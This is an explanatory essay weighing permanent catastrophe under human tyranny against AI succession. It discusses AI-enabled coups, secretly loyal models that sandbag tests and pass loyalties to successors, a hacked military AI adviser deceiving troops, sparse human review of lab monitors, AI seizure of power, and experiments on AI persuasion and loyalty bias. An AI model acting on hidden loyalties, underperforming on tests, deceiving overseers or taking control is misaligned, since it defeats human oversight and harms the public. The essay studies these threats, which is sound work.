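# Catastrophic Value Failure Under Human Control and Under AI Succession

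## What exactly is being compared?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence worry about two kinds of permanent disaster. In one, a person or small group uses powerful AI to take over the world and rules it badly, perhaps forever. In the other, AI systems take control and use the world for things that have no value. Tom Davidson compared the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a January 2025 essay from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. He ended it "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover".

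Many readers disagreed on the forum LessWrong, where Davidson first posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One wrote that the essay's own arguments, if anything, supported the opposite conclusion. Another objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to wipe people out, because almost no competent human wants human extinction. A third wanted a broader comparison between the average world in which people control advanced AI and the average world in which AI is in control, since even control by the US government might not turn out well.

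Some of this disagreement is about facts nobody knows yet, but much of it comes from people using the same words to compare different things.

### The terms

Human control here means a future in which people, whether many or few, make the decisions that matter, usually using powerful AI. A democracy with AI advisers counts, and so does a dictatorship with AI police. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A dictator can set goals and achieve them while millions of his subjects can do neither, so calling a future "human-controlled" tells us very little about how most people in it fare.

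AI succession means a future in which AI systems, not people, hold lasting control over what happens. Delegating a task gives an AI much less control than that. For example, someone who lets a car drive itself still chooses the destination and can sell the car.

Catastrophic value failure is the permanent or near-permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Under human control, it could take the form of a stable tyranny. A ruler might replace soldiers, police and censors with AI systems that never desert or take bribes, and with the usual causes of collapse removed, the regime might last for thousands of years. Under AI succession, it could result from value-empty optimization, the efficient pursuit of a goal whose fulfilment is worth nothing. The standard example is an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible.

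These labels don't cover every possibility. Chin and colleagues point out that AI systems could accidentally wreck the supply of food or money, and that the disruption could leave neither people nor AI in control. Such a collapse fits neither label well, and it matters to this comparison only if people never recover.

### Empty futures and bad ones

A future can fail by containing nothing of value, or by containing a great deal that is worse than nothing. On an illustrative scale, a very good future scores 100 and a lifeless universe scores 0. The paperclip universe also scores about 0, because nobody in it enjoys or suffers anything, so the loss is about 100. A future in which a ruler keeps billions of people in torment might score −100, a loss of 200. The risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is called s-risk.

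Davidson's essay uses both kinds of failure but applies them differently to AI and humans. The worry about AI systems that learn mostly from automated tasks is that they would use the future for something "mostly without any value", while the worry about a human ruler includes sadism and revenge. This difference explains how one LessWrong reader could hold that extinction by AI may be preferable to rule by people willing to impose severe suffering. Another replied, in effect, that almost nothing is as bad as extinction, apart from torture on the scale of an s-risk, because people's situation can still improve as long as they exist.

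Where the zero lies, and how much value an empty future loses, also depend on one's ethics. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views of human extinction into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the way it happens is bad, through death, fear and pain. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything good that would have followed. Pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity ceased to exist. Defining catastrophic failure as the loss of value the future *could have had* means adopting a further-loss view. Someone who holds an equivalence view would judge a quick and painless extinction far more mildly, and would probably consider a long tyranny much worse than such an extinction.

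### Three routes to AI succession

People could hand over control deliberately, and whether they should became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. They draw an analogy with self-driving cars, arguing that once an AI visibly prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting any surrender of human free will and said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reads that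 reply as separating whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more work and make more decisions on their own. In this comparison, only machines governing people counts as succession.

Much apparent support for a handover is a forecast that it will happen. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes an industry assumption that AI will displace people in steering society. Ball told Mills that some who expect this think it good and others don't. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who saw permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as unavoidable. He did not prefer this outcome, but he was more afraid that everyone would die. His judgment compares AI rule with extinction and leaves open how it compares with a future run by people, which he had already ruled out. *Dario Amodei disavowed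 AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) uses the term "AI handoverism" only for the belief that humanity *should* give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future.

Humans could also lose control gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up or any AI plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers, workers spend their wages, and governments depend on citizens' taxes and cooperation. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight lose to competitors that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that gain from the change can then use their money to influence policy and public opinion, which speeds it up.

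Drifting into AI succession becomes partly a choice when enough people are willing to let it happen. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch, who coined "successionism" for the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors, expected that 1 to 10% of people would willingly tolerate the replacement of humans throughout the economy. He expected them to gain power by doing so until AI replaced them too.

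The remaining route is seizure. In the most familiar version, a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then suddenly takes over. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places this version at one end of a range, with gradual ceding of control at the other.

Most published comparisons of human and AI rule compare seizures of power. Davidson explicitly compares the average human who would actually seize power with the average AI that would. Conditioning on takeover in this way suits someone who wants to know which coup to fear more. It suits the succession threshold much less well, because that threshold concerns a choice people make knowingly. It is the highest probability of failure under AI succession at which handing over control would still be better in expectation than keeping it in human hands.

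If an AI seizes power, its training to accept human authority has failed. If people instead choose to hand power to an AI after years of testing, they have no such evidence of failure, although a patient deceiver would look the same until the handover. The human alternative also differs, because a handover gives up the whole range of futures that people might have run, including muddling democracies as well as tyrannies. A finding that human usurpers would be worse than AI usurpers is therefore weak evidence about whether to hand over power.

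### Probability, severity, persistence and correlation

How likely a failure is and how bad it would be if it happened are different questions, but they are easily confused, as an exchange under Davidson's post shows. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) is easy, and wrong if it is hard. Davidson agreed that the difficulty of alignment changes the chance of an AI takeover, but asked whether it also changes how bad a takeover would be, which was the essay's subject. Evhub answered that it changes both, since whatever makes an AI more inclined to take over probably makes its values worse too.

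The distinction matters for what people should do. Suppose that a human takeover would cause a loss of 150 on the scale above and has a probability of 5%, while an AI takeover would cause a loss of 100 and has a probability of 20%. The human takeover would be worse if it happened, as Davidson suspects, but its expected loss is 7.5, against 20 for the AI takeover. Someone who accepted these invented numbers should still put most of their effort into preventing the AI takeover.

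*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report meant to help governments prepare for losing control of AI, places scenarios on two axes: severity, or how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. The report uses economic impact as a stand-in for both. That may work for national emergencies, but it would mislead here, because an economy can boom under a tyrant and economic output can't distinguish an empty universe from one full of torment. The two axes are still worth keeping separate. A tyranny that falls after eighty years may be among the worst things that ever happened and yet leave nearly all of the future intact. If a tyranny instead achieves lock-in, fixing its values or institutions so firmly that nobody can change them later, nearly all of the future may be lost.

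The comparison must also account for the correlation between the two risks, because the same average risks can support different decisions. Suppose that each side has a 30% chance of failure on average, and that half of all possible worlds are careful and half careless. If carelessness raises both risks from 10% to 50%, switching from human control to AI succession would not reduce the risk in either kind of world. If instead the risks move in opposite directions, so that one is 50% wherever the other is 10%, people who could tell which kind of world they lived in could always pick the safer side and face a 10% risk instead of 30%.

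### Obedience and goodness

Whether solving the alignment problem would settle all this depends on what "aligned" means. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained the narrow sense, intent alignment, on the podcast AXRP (2021). In this sense, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. His example of misalignment is an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

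Suppose a chief of secret police tells an AI to read every private message in the country and pick out the people most likely to protest. The AI does this diligently, asks when an order is unclear, and reports its own mistakes. By the narrow definition, it is perfectly aligned with its operator. An AI that secretly left names off the list would be misaligned, though most people would be glad it did so. Intent alignment describes the relation between an AI and whoever gives it orders, so its value depends on whether those orders are good.

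An AI that reliably obeys would therefore remove the main reason to fear a seizure by AI, but it would leave the human failures in place or make them easier to bring about. It might not stop drift either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop it, since firms that each have an obedient AI could still push people out of the economy by competing.

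Some histories also belong on both sides of the comparison. For example, a general might seize power in an AI-enabled coup, in which advanced AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers that plotters once needed. The AI then runs the police, drafts the decrees and supplies all his information about the country. He has dismissed everyone who could have overruled him, so nobody is left who could overrule the AI, and if its goals differ from his, he may end up signing whatever it puts in front of him. In Chin and colleagues' terms, he would then have kept control at one level (who goes to prison) and lost it at a higher one (what the regime is for).

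One of Davidson's readers argued that the two forms of takeover "are not absolutely distinct", because any human who takes over will see, decide and act through AI, and any AI that takes over will come from a human organisation. Under the definitions above, the general's regime begins as a human failure and counts as AI succession once the AI holds lasting control. Adding an estimate for tyranny to an estimate for AI takeover could therefore count it twice.

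## How could people use AI to impose a lasting tyranny?

A general who lets AI run his police, ministries and spies no longer needs other people the way every earlier dictator did. Those dictators relied on soldiers to carry the guns, officials to process the arrests, and workers to produce the wealth that paid for both. Any of these people could refuse, desert or strike.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that rulers' dependence on other people to carry out their orders spreads power through society, even under a dictatorship, and that sufficiently advanced AI would end that dependence. One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The check is imperfect, since the next official in line carried out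 the order, but the refusals caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency.

Small forces have sometimes taken over a country. Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, and 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. But these plotters needed the rest of the army to stand aside. In mature democracies, plotters can't count on this, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few happened in such countries.

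Rulers have also needed their citizens economically. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states funded by AI profits, which have a precedent in oil-rich countries, whose governments are often less accountable than those funded by taxes. Davidson told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on pressing global problems, that AI seems likely to end a country's need for an empowered and healthy population to stay competitive. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI dramatically reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, but notes that AI doesn't originate authoritarian practices.

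The full argument assumes that AI will beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, that robots will be able to do a soldier's job, and that there will be a lot of such AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, that one company would control the equivalent of one million to ten billion human workers.

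### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

The first of the report's three risk factors is singular loyalty. A leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but developers could build an AI workforce that simply obeys one person.

Government and military AI probably won't help a leader break the law by default, since there will be a lot of pressure to make it follow the law. But this could happen without anyone planning a coup. Suppose that tensions with a rival power are rising and the military is buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he has a legitimate reason to want the robots to obey him. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first. Years later he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

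It is hard to write the right rule in advance for when military AI should refuse orders. Laws, orders and ethics conflict, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI system may also be easier to fool than a human officer because it may know less about what is happening outside. A leader with exclusive access to strong AI advisers could have them search for a legal argument that his robots would accept but human officers would reject. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for legality. To guard against coups, a military would need AI that sometimes refuses a commander who insists that his order is lawful, and many people won't want to trust a machine with that judgment.

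Anthropic has written such a refusal into *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the rules for its AI model, Claude. The document starts from the same history of tyrants needing the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that this constitution doesn't govern the version of Claude that the US military uses.

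A contract did limit military use of Claude. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to give up two limits. A former Trump administration official told the political writer Yascha Mounk that these covered mass domestic surveillance and weapons that find, track and kill people with no human involved. The department's wording would make the law the only limit, and the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. It also leaves open who decides what is lawful when a president and a court disagree. The refusal shows that a private company can resist government pressure, but the public's protection from AI surveillance still depended partly on the terms of a procurement contract.

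Some AI models seem to become loyal to the person they report to without being asked. In an experiment in *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut its investment spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, and a cut would help to reach it. The researchers told every model to be objective, but varied two sentences of the instructions so that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor.

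That gap is small and statistically shaky, and three of the eight models, none of them among today's strongest, showed no such effect when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up gave clearer results. Among models reporting to the chief executive, the extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus was his and 4.2 points when it was another executive's. Biasing a budget recommendation is very different from helping with a coup, but the models did it despite explicit instructions to be objective, which suggests that telling an AI workforce to be impartial won't reliably make it so. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems show a related bias, downplaying controversies about the companies that made them.

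### Hidden loyalties

The second risk factor is AI that appears to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else, which is harder for opponents to object to than open loyalty to one leader. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, who define a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. These loyalties vary in how wide a range of situations triggers them and how freely the model chooses its actions. At the narrow end is an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger sets off a fixed action. A coup would need something nearer the other end, a system that judges for itself when and how to help the actor it secretly serves.

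Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to use AI to seize power is the head of a leading AI company. He could gradually replace his researchers with AI systems that openly answer to him, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design its successors to share the loyalty, and it could perform badly on tests when a poor result was useful. The government would then buy military systems from the company, or from contractors who rely on the company's AI to design theirs. Military inspections would come too late, because the inspectors would examine only the final products, after the loyalty had already been passed on.

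The plotter is most vulnerable at the first step, because someone may notice while people still work on the models or AI systems that aren't loyal to him check the work. In April 2025 the authors judged that doing this to a prominent model undetected would be very difficult, but they expected the automation of AI research to make it much easier.

That automation is now well advanced. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI writes more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, where about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August 2026. The share of the company's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity there each week, and people read about 50 of them. The paper is mainly concerned with AI that has bad goals of its own,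 but having so few people see the work would also help a human plotter. People still set the broad direction of research and make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies expect full automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028.

Auditors' chances of catching a hidden loyalty depend a lot on what they are allowed to see. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits mostly missed loyalties planted in small models, while checks of the training data caught them. This is fairly encouraging if independent people get to check the data, but much less so if the person who planted the loyalty owns it.

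### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

The third risk factor is a few people having much better AI than everyone else, which is dangerous even if the army and government use no AI. If everyone had similar AI, rivals could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues expect this gap to arise in two ways.

Control of AI could become concentrated if fewer organisations stay at the frontier, either because training costs keep rising or because a government merges the leading projects for security. This may not happen, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by about a factor of three a year. Other groups can often copy a frontier model within a year or two, and more than twenty have trained near-frontier models since 2020. Some researchers acknowledge all this and still think the pressure towards concentration is stronger. Much depends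 on how much advantage a year's lead gives. If AI automates AI research, Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the next four months would bring as much software progress as three years did before, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

The other way is for power to become concentrated inside an AI project. Researchers can currently use their company's best models because their work requires them. Once AI does that work, access may shrink to a few executives and officials, and outsiders may not know how capable the systems are. Some of this has already happened. Pistillo and colleagues describe the agents that companies run internally as the real frontier of AI capability, and they complain that companies disclose information about these agents voluntarily and sporadically, with each company using its own measures.

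These advantages reinforce one another. Someone with sole access to the best AI can ask it how to get systems loyal to them into the army, or have it plant loyalties that nobody else's AI is good enough to detect.

### Who could stage such a coup?

Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as people who could use AI to seize power. They make no claim about how many of them would want to. They think the most plausible plotter starts out seeking much less power than he ends up with.

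A head of state has the easiest path to open loyalty, because soldiers and officials are already supposed to obey him. He may not need a coup in the usual sense. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let him use all of them, for example to prosecute opponents selectively or to monitor everyone the law allows. He could then remove the remaining checks on his power one at a time.

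Military officials have more direct access to weapons. In one of the report's scenarios, a few officers can use the most advanced hacking tools, and most of the military relies on the same AI adviser. The officers stage a coup and hack the adviser so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody resists, because each unit believes the others have accepted the coup.

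The head of an AI project would have to build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others use, or build a force of his own. In the past nobody could raise a private army quietly, because it took thousands of people and many years. A company with automated factories might do it in months, with no employees left to report it. The most dangerous position probably combines these roles. In one imagined scenario, a government puts all advanced AI work under one director, who replaces his researchers with obedient AI and has it plant hidden loyalties in the military's new systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict, combat robots surround the White House on the director's orders.

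No single safeguard covers all three. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers would make a coup much harder for a treacherous company, but it would do little to stop a president if every supplier had built its robots to obey him. The report therefore also recommends that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several outside groups have access to the strongest models.

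### From seizing a country to dominating the world

A coup in one country would be terrible for its people, but it would not by itself ruin humanity's future. An 80,000 Hours article on lasting tyranny, or "stable totalitarianism," divides the path to it into three stages. A regime has to emerge, then dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself, perhaps with AI that keeps pursuing the dictator's goals after his death.

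Establishing a tyranny is easier than making it last, and history has many examples of brutal regimes. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. When the article appeared, slightly more than half of countries were democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's annual survey, now counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. It reports that 74% of people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005, and that 28% live in closed autocracies. A record 44 countries are becoming more autocratic, while 18 are becoming more democratic.

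The 74% depends heavily on how V-Dem classifies a few enormous countries, including India, and the average *country* is only about 10% less democratic than at the 2012 peak. Autocracies can also become democracies, and 70% of those that start to democratise succeed. For this comparison, though, the countries that lead in AI matter most. China is among the least democratic countries in the survey. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy. Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, though elections remained largely unaffected.

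Earlier regimes failed at domination. A regime could try to conquer much of the world, as Hitler did when he set out to take the European "heartland" as a base for global power. Large-scale conquest has become rare in the past 50 years, but 80,000 Hours doesn't find this very reassuring after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which American precision weapons and computers proved overwhelming, as evidence that technology could make conquest more likely to succeed. A state with a similar lead in AI might win by threats alone. The Gulf War is a limited precedent, however, because the United States was driving an army out of Kuwait and wasn't trying to govern Iraq.

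A regime could also gain power by capturing a state that is already strong. The Nazis became dangerous to the world mainly by taking control of Germany. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the likeliest way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, since a regime that permanently held one great power would influence matters such as who governs space. Capturing a world government would be the worst case, because no outside country would be left to oppose the regime. The economist Bryan Caplan worries that fear of disasters, including those caused by AI, could push governments to build the surveillance that such a regime would need.

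### Would aligned superintelligence end democracy anyway?

The dangers described so far depend on something going wrong, such as a badly designed chain of command or a treacherous executive. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person, would by default end liberal democracy even without such failures. Liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, but whoever controlled an ASI could defeat all opposition. From then on, people would have rights only as long as the controller let them, even if the ASI were perfectly aligned and no matter which country built it.

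In the essay's example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first ASI, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, DARPA can refuse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a similar scenario, which it calls "snap coups", and adds that the person in control might be an engineer or a hacker who had slipped in a backdoor.

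The essay describes two ways democracy might survive. AI might progress slowly and spread widely, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the one before it. Or the ASI itself might protect democracy and refuse any order that violated people's liberties. But then it would have to resist correction on that point, so its designers could never fix a mistake they had made there. It might also lock in today's form of government and keep people from finding a better one. The essay therefore claims only that democracy ends by default.

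The best reply, from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, was that the argument assumes one actor will gain decisive, uncontested control before anyone else can respond. Nothing guarantees this, because dozens of serious competitors in rival countries are racing at the same time. Overwhelming force didn't give the United States stable control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. People could have made the same prediction of inevitable tyranny about nuclear weapons, but what followed was dangerous, not totalitarian. People inside organisations also defect, leak and sabotage when their bosses try to seize power illegitimately. The commenter expected a messy, contested outcome that would preserve more of democracy than the essay's title implies. On LessWrong, others added that several ASIs might police one another, and that a government would step in before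 an agency like DARPA got that far.

These objections aren't equally strong. Occupations fail and insiders defect because rulers need people to cooperate, and AI could remove that need. An occupying army of robots wouldn't need local recruits, and an AI workforce might contain no whistleblowers. The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness, because a bomb can destroy a city but can't police it. If the government steps in first, control passes from the head of a laboratory to a head of state, who could also use it to seize power.

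The point about rivals is much stronger. An ASI that can defeat an army may not be able to defeat another ASI of similar strength, and a lead of a few months might not be enough. The commenter also noted that if ASI means something like a very large team of geniuses in a data centre, it will still depend on its host country for energy and staff for some time. The argument that ASI leads to dictatorship by default therefore depends on a large, lasting lead, or on hidden loyalties that spread before rivals notice.

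Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a broader case for optimism in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that forecasts of permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies defy similar predictions of crisis. They defend markets and democracy as the best way to navigate even the far future. The record they point to is real, but those institutions have always been staffed by people who could refuse to cooperate, so it is weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need human staff. Rivalry between countries is also a limited safeguard. It can stop any one ruler from dominating the world while doing little to protect citizens from their own governments, so the world might have several competing tyrannies instead of one.

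## How could manipulation or misuse ruin a future that people still control?

A country can avoid every kind of coup and still go badly wrong. People may keep voting, companies may keep obeying the law, and officials may keep doing what the voters ask. But if AI has reshaped what the voters want, the country will still pursue the wrong ends. Companies, governments and political movements have an obvious motive to use AI this way, because they don't need to coerce people who already share their aims.

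### Why manipulation damages values as well as power

People living under a dictator may be powerless, but they usually know that something is wrong and can act on their grievances if the regime weakens. Manipulation can keep people from having those grievances. Suppose most people in a country get their news, advice and company from one firm's AI, which over twenty years gently teaches them that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter. Journalists, judges and voters normally catch a country's moral mistakes, but the AI has taught them too, so they see nothing to correct in a cruel foreign policy, and a free election only confirms it. These citizens are still in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they can set goals and achieve them, but they have lost the ability to notice that the goals are bad.

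AI safety writer Wei Dai calls weaknesses like this "human safety problems". He compares people to machine-learning systems, which often behave sensibly on inputs like those in their training but fail badly on others. Researchers can deliberately build inputs that trigger a failure, such as a picture with tiny changes that make a program misread it. Dai suspects that human values are also reliable only in a fairly small range of familiar situations.

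If he is right, even a well-meaning AI could corrupt them. An AI that tries to find out what a person wants most is in effect searching for whatever produces the strongest response. It might find something more addictive than video games, or a moral argument that is wrong but almost impossible to resist.

Deliberate manipulation is worse because attack is easier than defence. Manipulation is easy to train because a manipulator can check whether the target now holds the desired view. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to test for the difference. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but then they would miss arguments that might improve their values. Dai also expects people with simple, fixed aims to have an advantage in this contest over people who are unsure what is right.

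One critic replied that humans can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, and that they have used such reasoning to cope with a world very unlike the one they evolved in. Dai accepted that patient discussion among friendly people might eventually reach correct judgments, but he thought it could go wrong for a long time first. He gave Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders alone had already overcome people's explicit reasoning.

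If a person's values are the standard, it is hard to explain how they can be mistaken, because a change in them just sets a new standard. People do change their values throughout life and often call it growing up. The best reply is probably to look at how the change came about, and to ask whether people would have accepted it if they had known beforehand who was behind it and why. Asking them afterwards is much less useful, since successful manipulation also changes their answer.

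*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a more practical standard based on deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a structured discussion. The study randomly assigned people to discuss one of twelve policy topics with one of six AI models, or to chat about travel, and compared any changes in opinion with those in the earlier polls. An AI is less worrying if it shifts people's opinions in the same direction as open discussion does. However, this comparison only works for questions that people have already discussed in such a poll, which rules out new moral questions.

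### What the persuasion experiments found

The largest experiments come from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

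Using personal information about the listener added less than half a point to persuasiveness, though many people had feared it would make AI propaganda very powerful. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best but made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 78% of its checkable claims right under other instructions and 62% when told to concentrate on information. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

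The technique is also inexpensive enough that a faction would not need a frontier laboratory to use it. The researchers had a second model choose a small open model's most persuasive replies, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial system.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, none did better than the AI average. The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable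 claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The people being persuaded could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

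One short conversation can therefore have a small effect on someone's opinions for most of a year. That is more than many sceptics would have guessed, but it is far less than a lasting change of values. The participants were rating British policies, and someone can change their mind about a tax without changing what they care about. None of these results shows that an AI has made anyone kinder, crueller or more obedient.

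The effects of years of daily conversation are much harder to study. *Talk2AI* (2026) had people discuss the same topic with the same model over four weeks, longer than most studies but much shorter than a childhood. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on manipulative dialogues with 1,035 people, measured beliefs only immediately afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is closer to Dai's worry because it studies real conversations. Its criteria cover exchanges in which an AI gives confident moral judgments instead of helping users work out their own values.

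Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not those that changed behaviour most. When Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

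That the shift in opinion fades is only partly reassuring, because a temporary shift can have permanent results. A 12.9-point swing that lasts two weeks is enough to win most referendums held in that time. If voters use the referendum to abolish future ones, they will have little chance to reverse the result when they change their minds back.

Some evidence suggests that people can protect themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation with an AI helped participants resist persuasion. Labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive, so people seem to need to know that the AI is trying to change their minds. A covert manipulator won't tell them this, and the citizens in the example above trust their AI because it has always been useful.

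### Propaganda outside the laboratory

Real campaigns look much less impressive than the experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

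The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their batches of social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

We can learn little from these cases about how many people changed their minds, since OpenAI could count likes and articles but not beliefs. It also sees only the campaigns it catches using its models. Still, the cases point to a real obstacle to persuading strangers on social media, who aren't paid to sit through a long political conversation as the people in the experiments were.

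Companies that make chatbots don't face this obstacle, because hundreds of millions of people already ask their chatbots questions every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a debate have equally good AI, whoever builds it can bias the outcome by choosing which positions it will argue for. If manipulation ever changes a society's values, it seems more likely to happen through a trusted assistant than through foreign trolls. A state could reach the same people by controlling the company.

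### When misuse is permanent

Misuse can cause its damage in a single day. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a running list of dangers begun by Wei Dai, now includes research tools good enough to lower the cost of weapons of mass destruction so dramatically that many people could destroy the world. An obedient AI would not protect against a user who wanted to do this.

The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access. If a million people had the means to cause mass death, and each had a one in 100 million chance per year of doing it, the yearly risk would be about 1%. With 100 million people and the same chance per person, it would be about 63%. This is the main argument for limiting access to the strongest systems to a few people, but doing so makes a coup easier.

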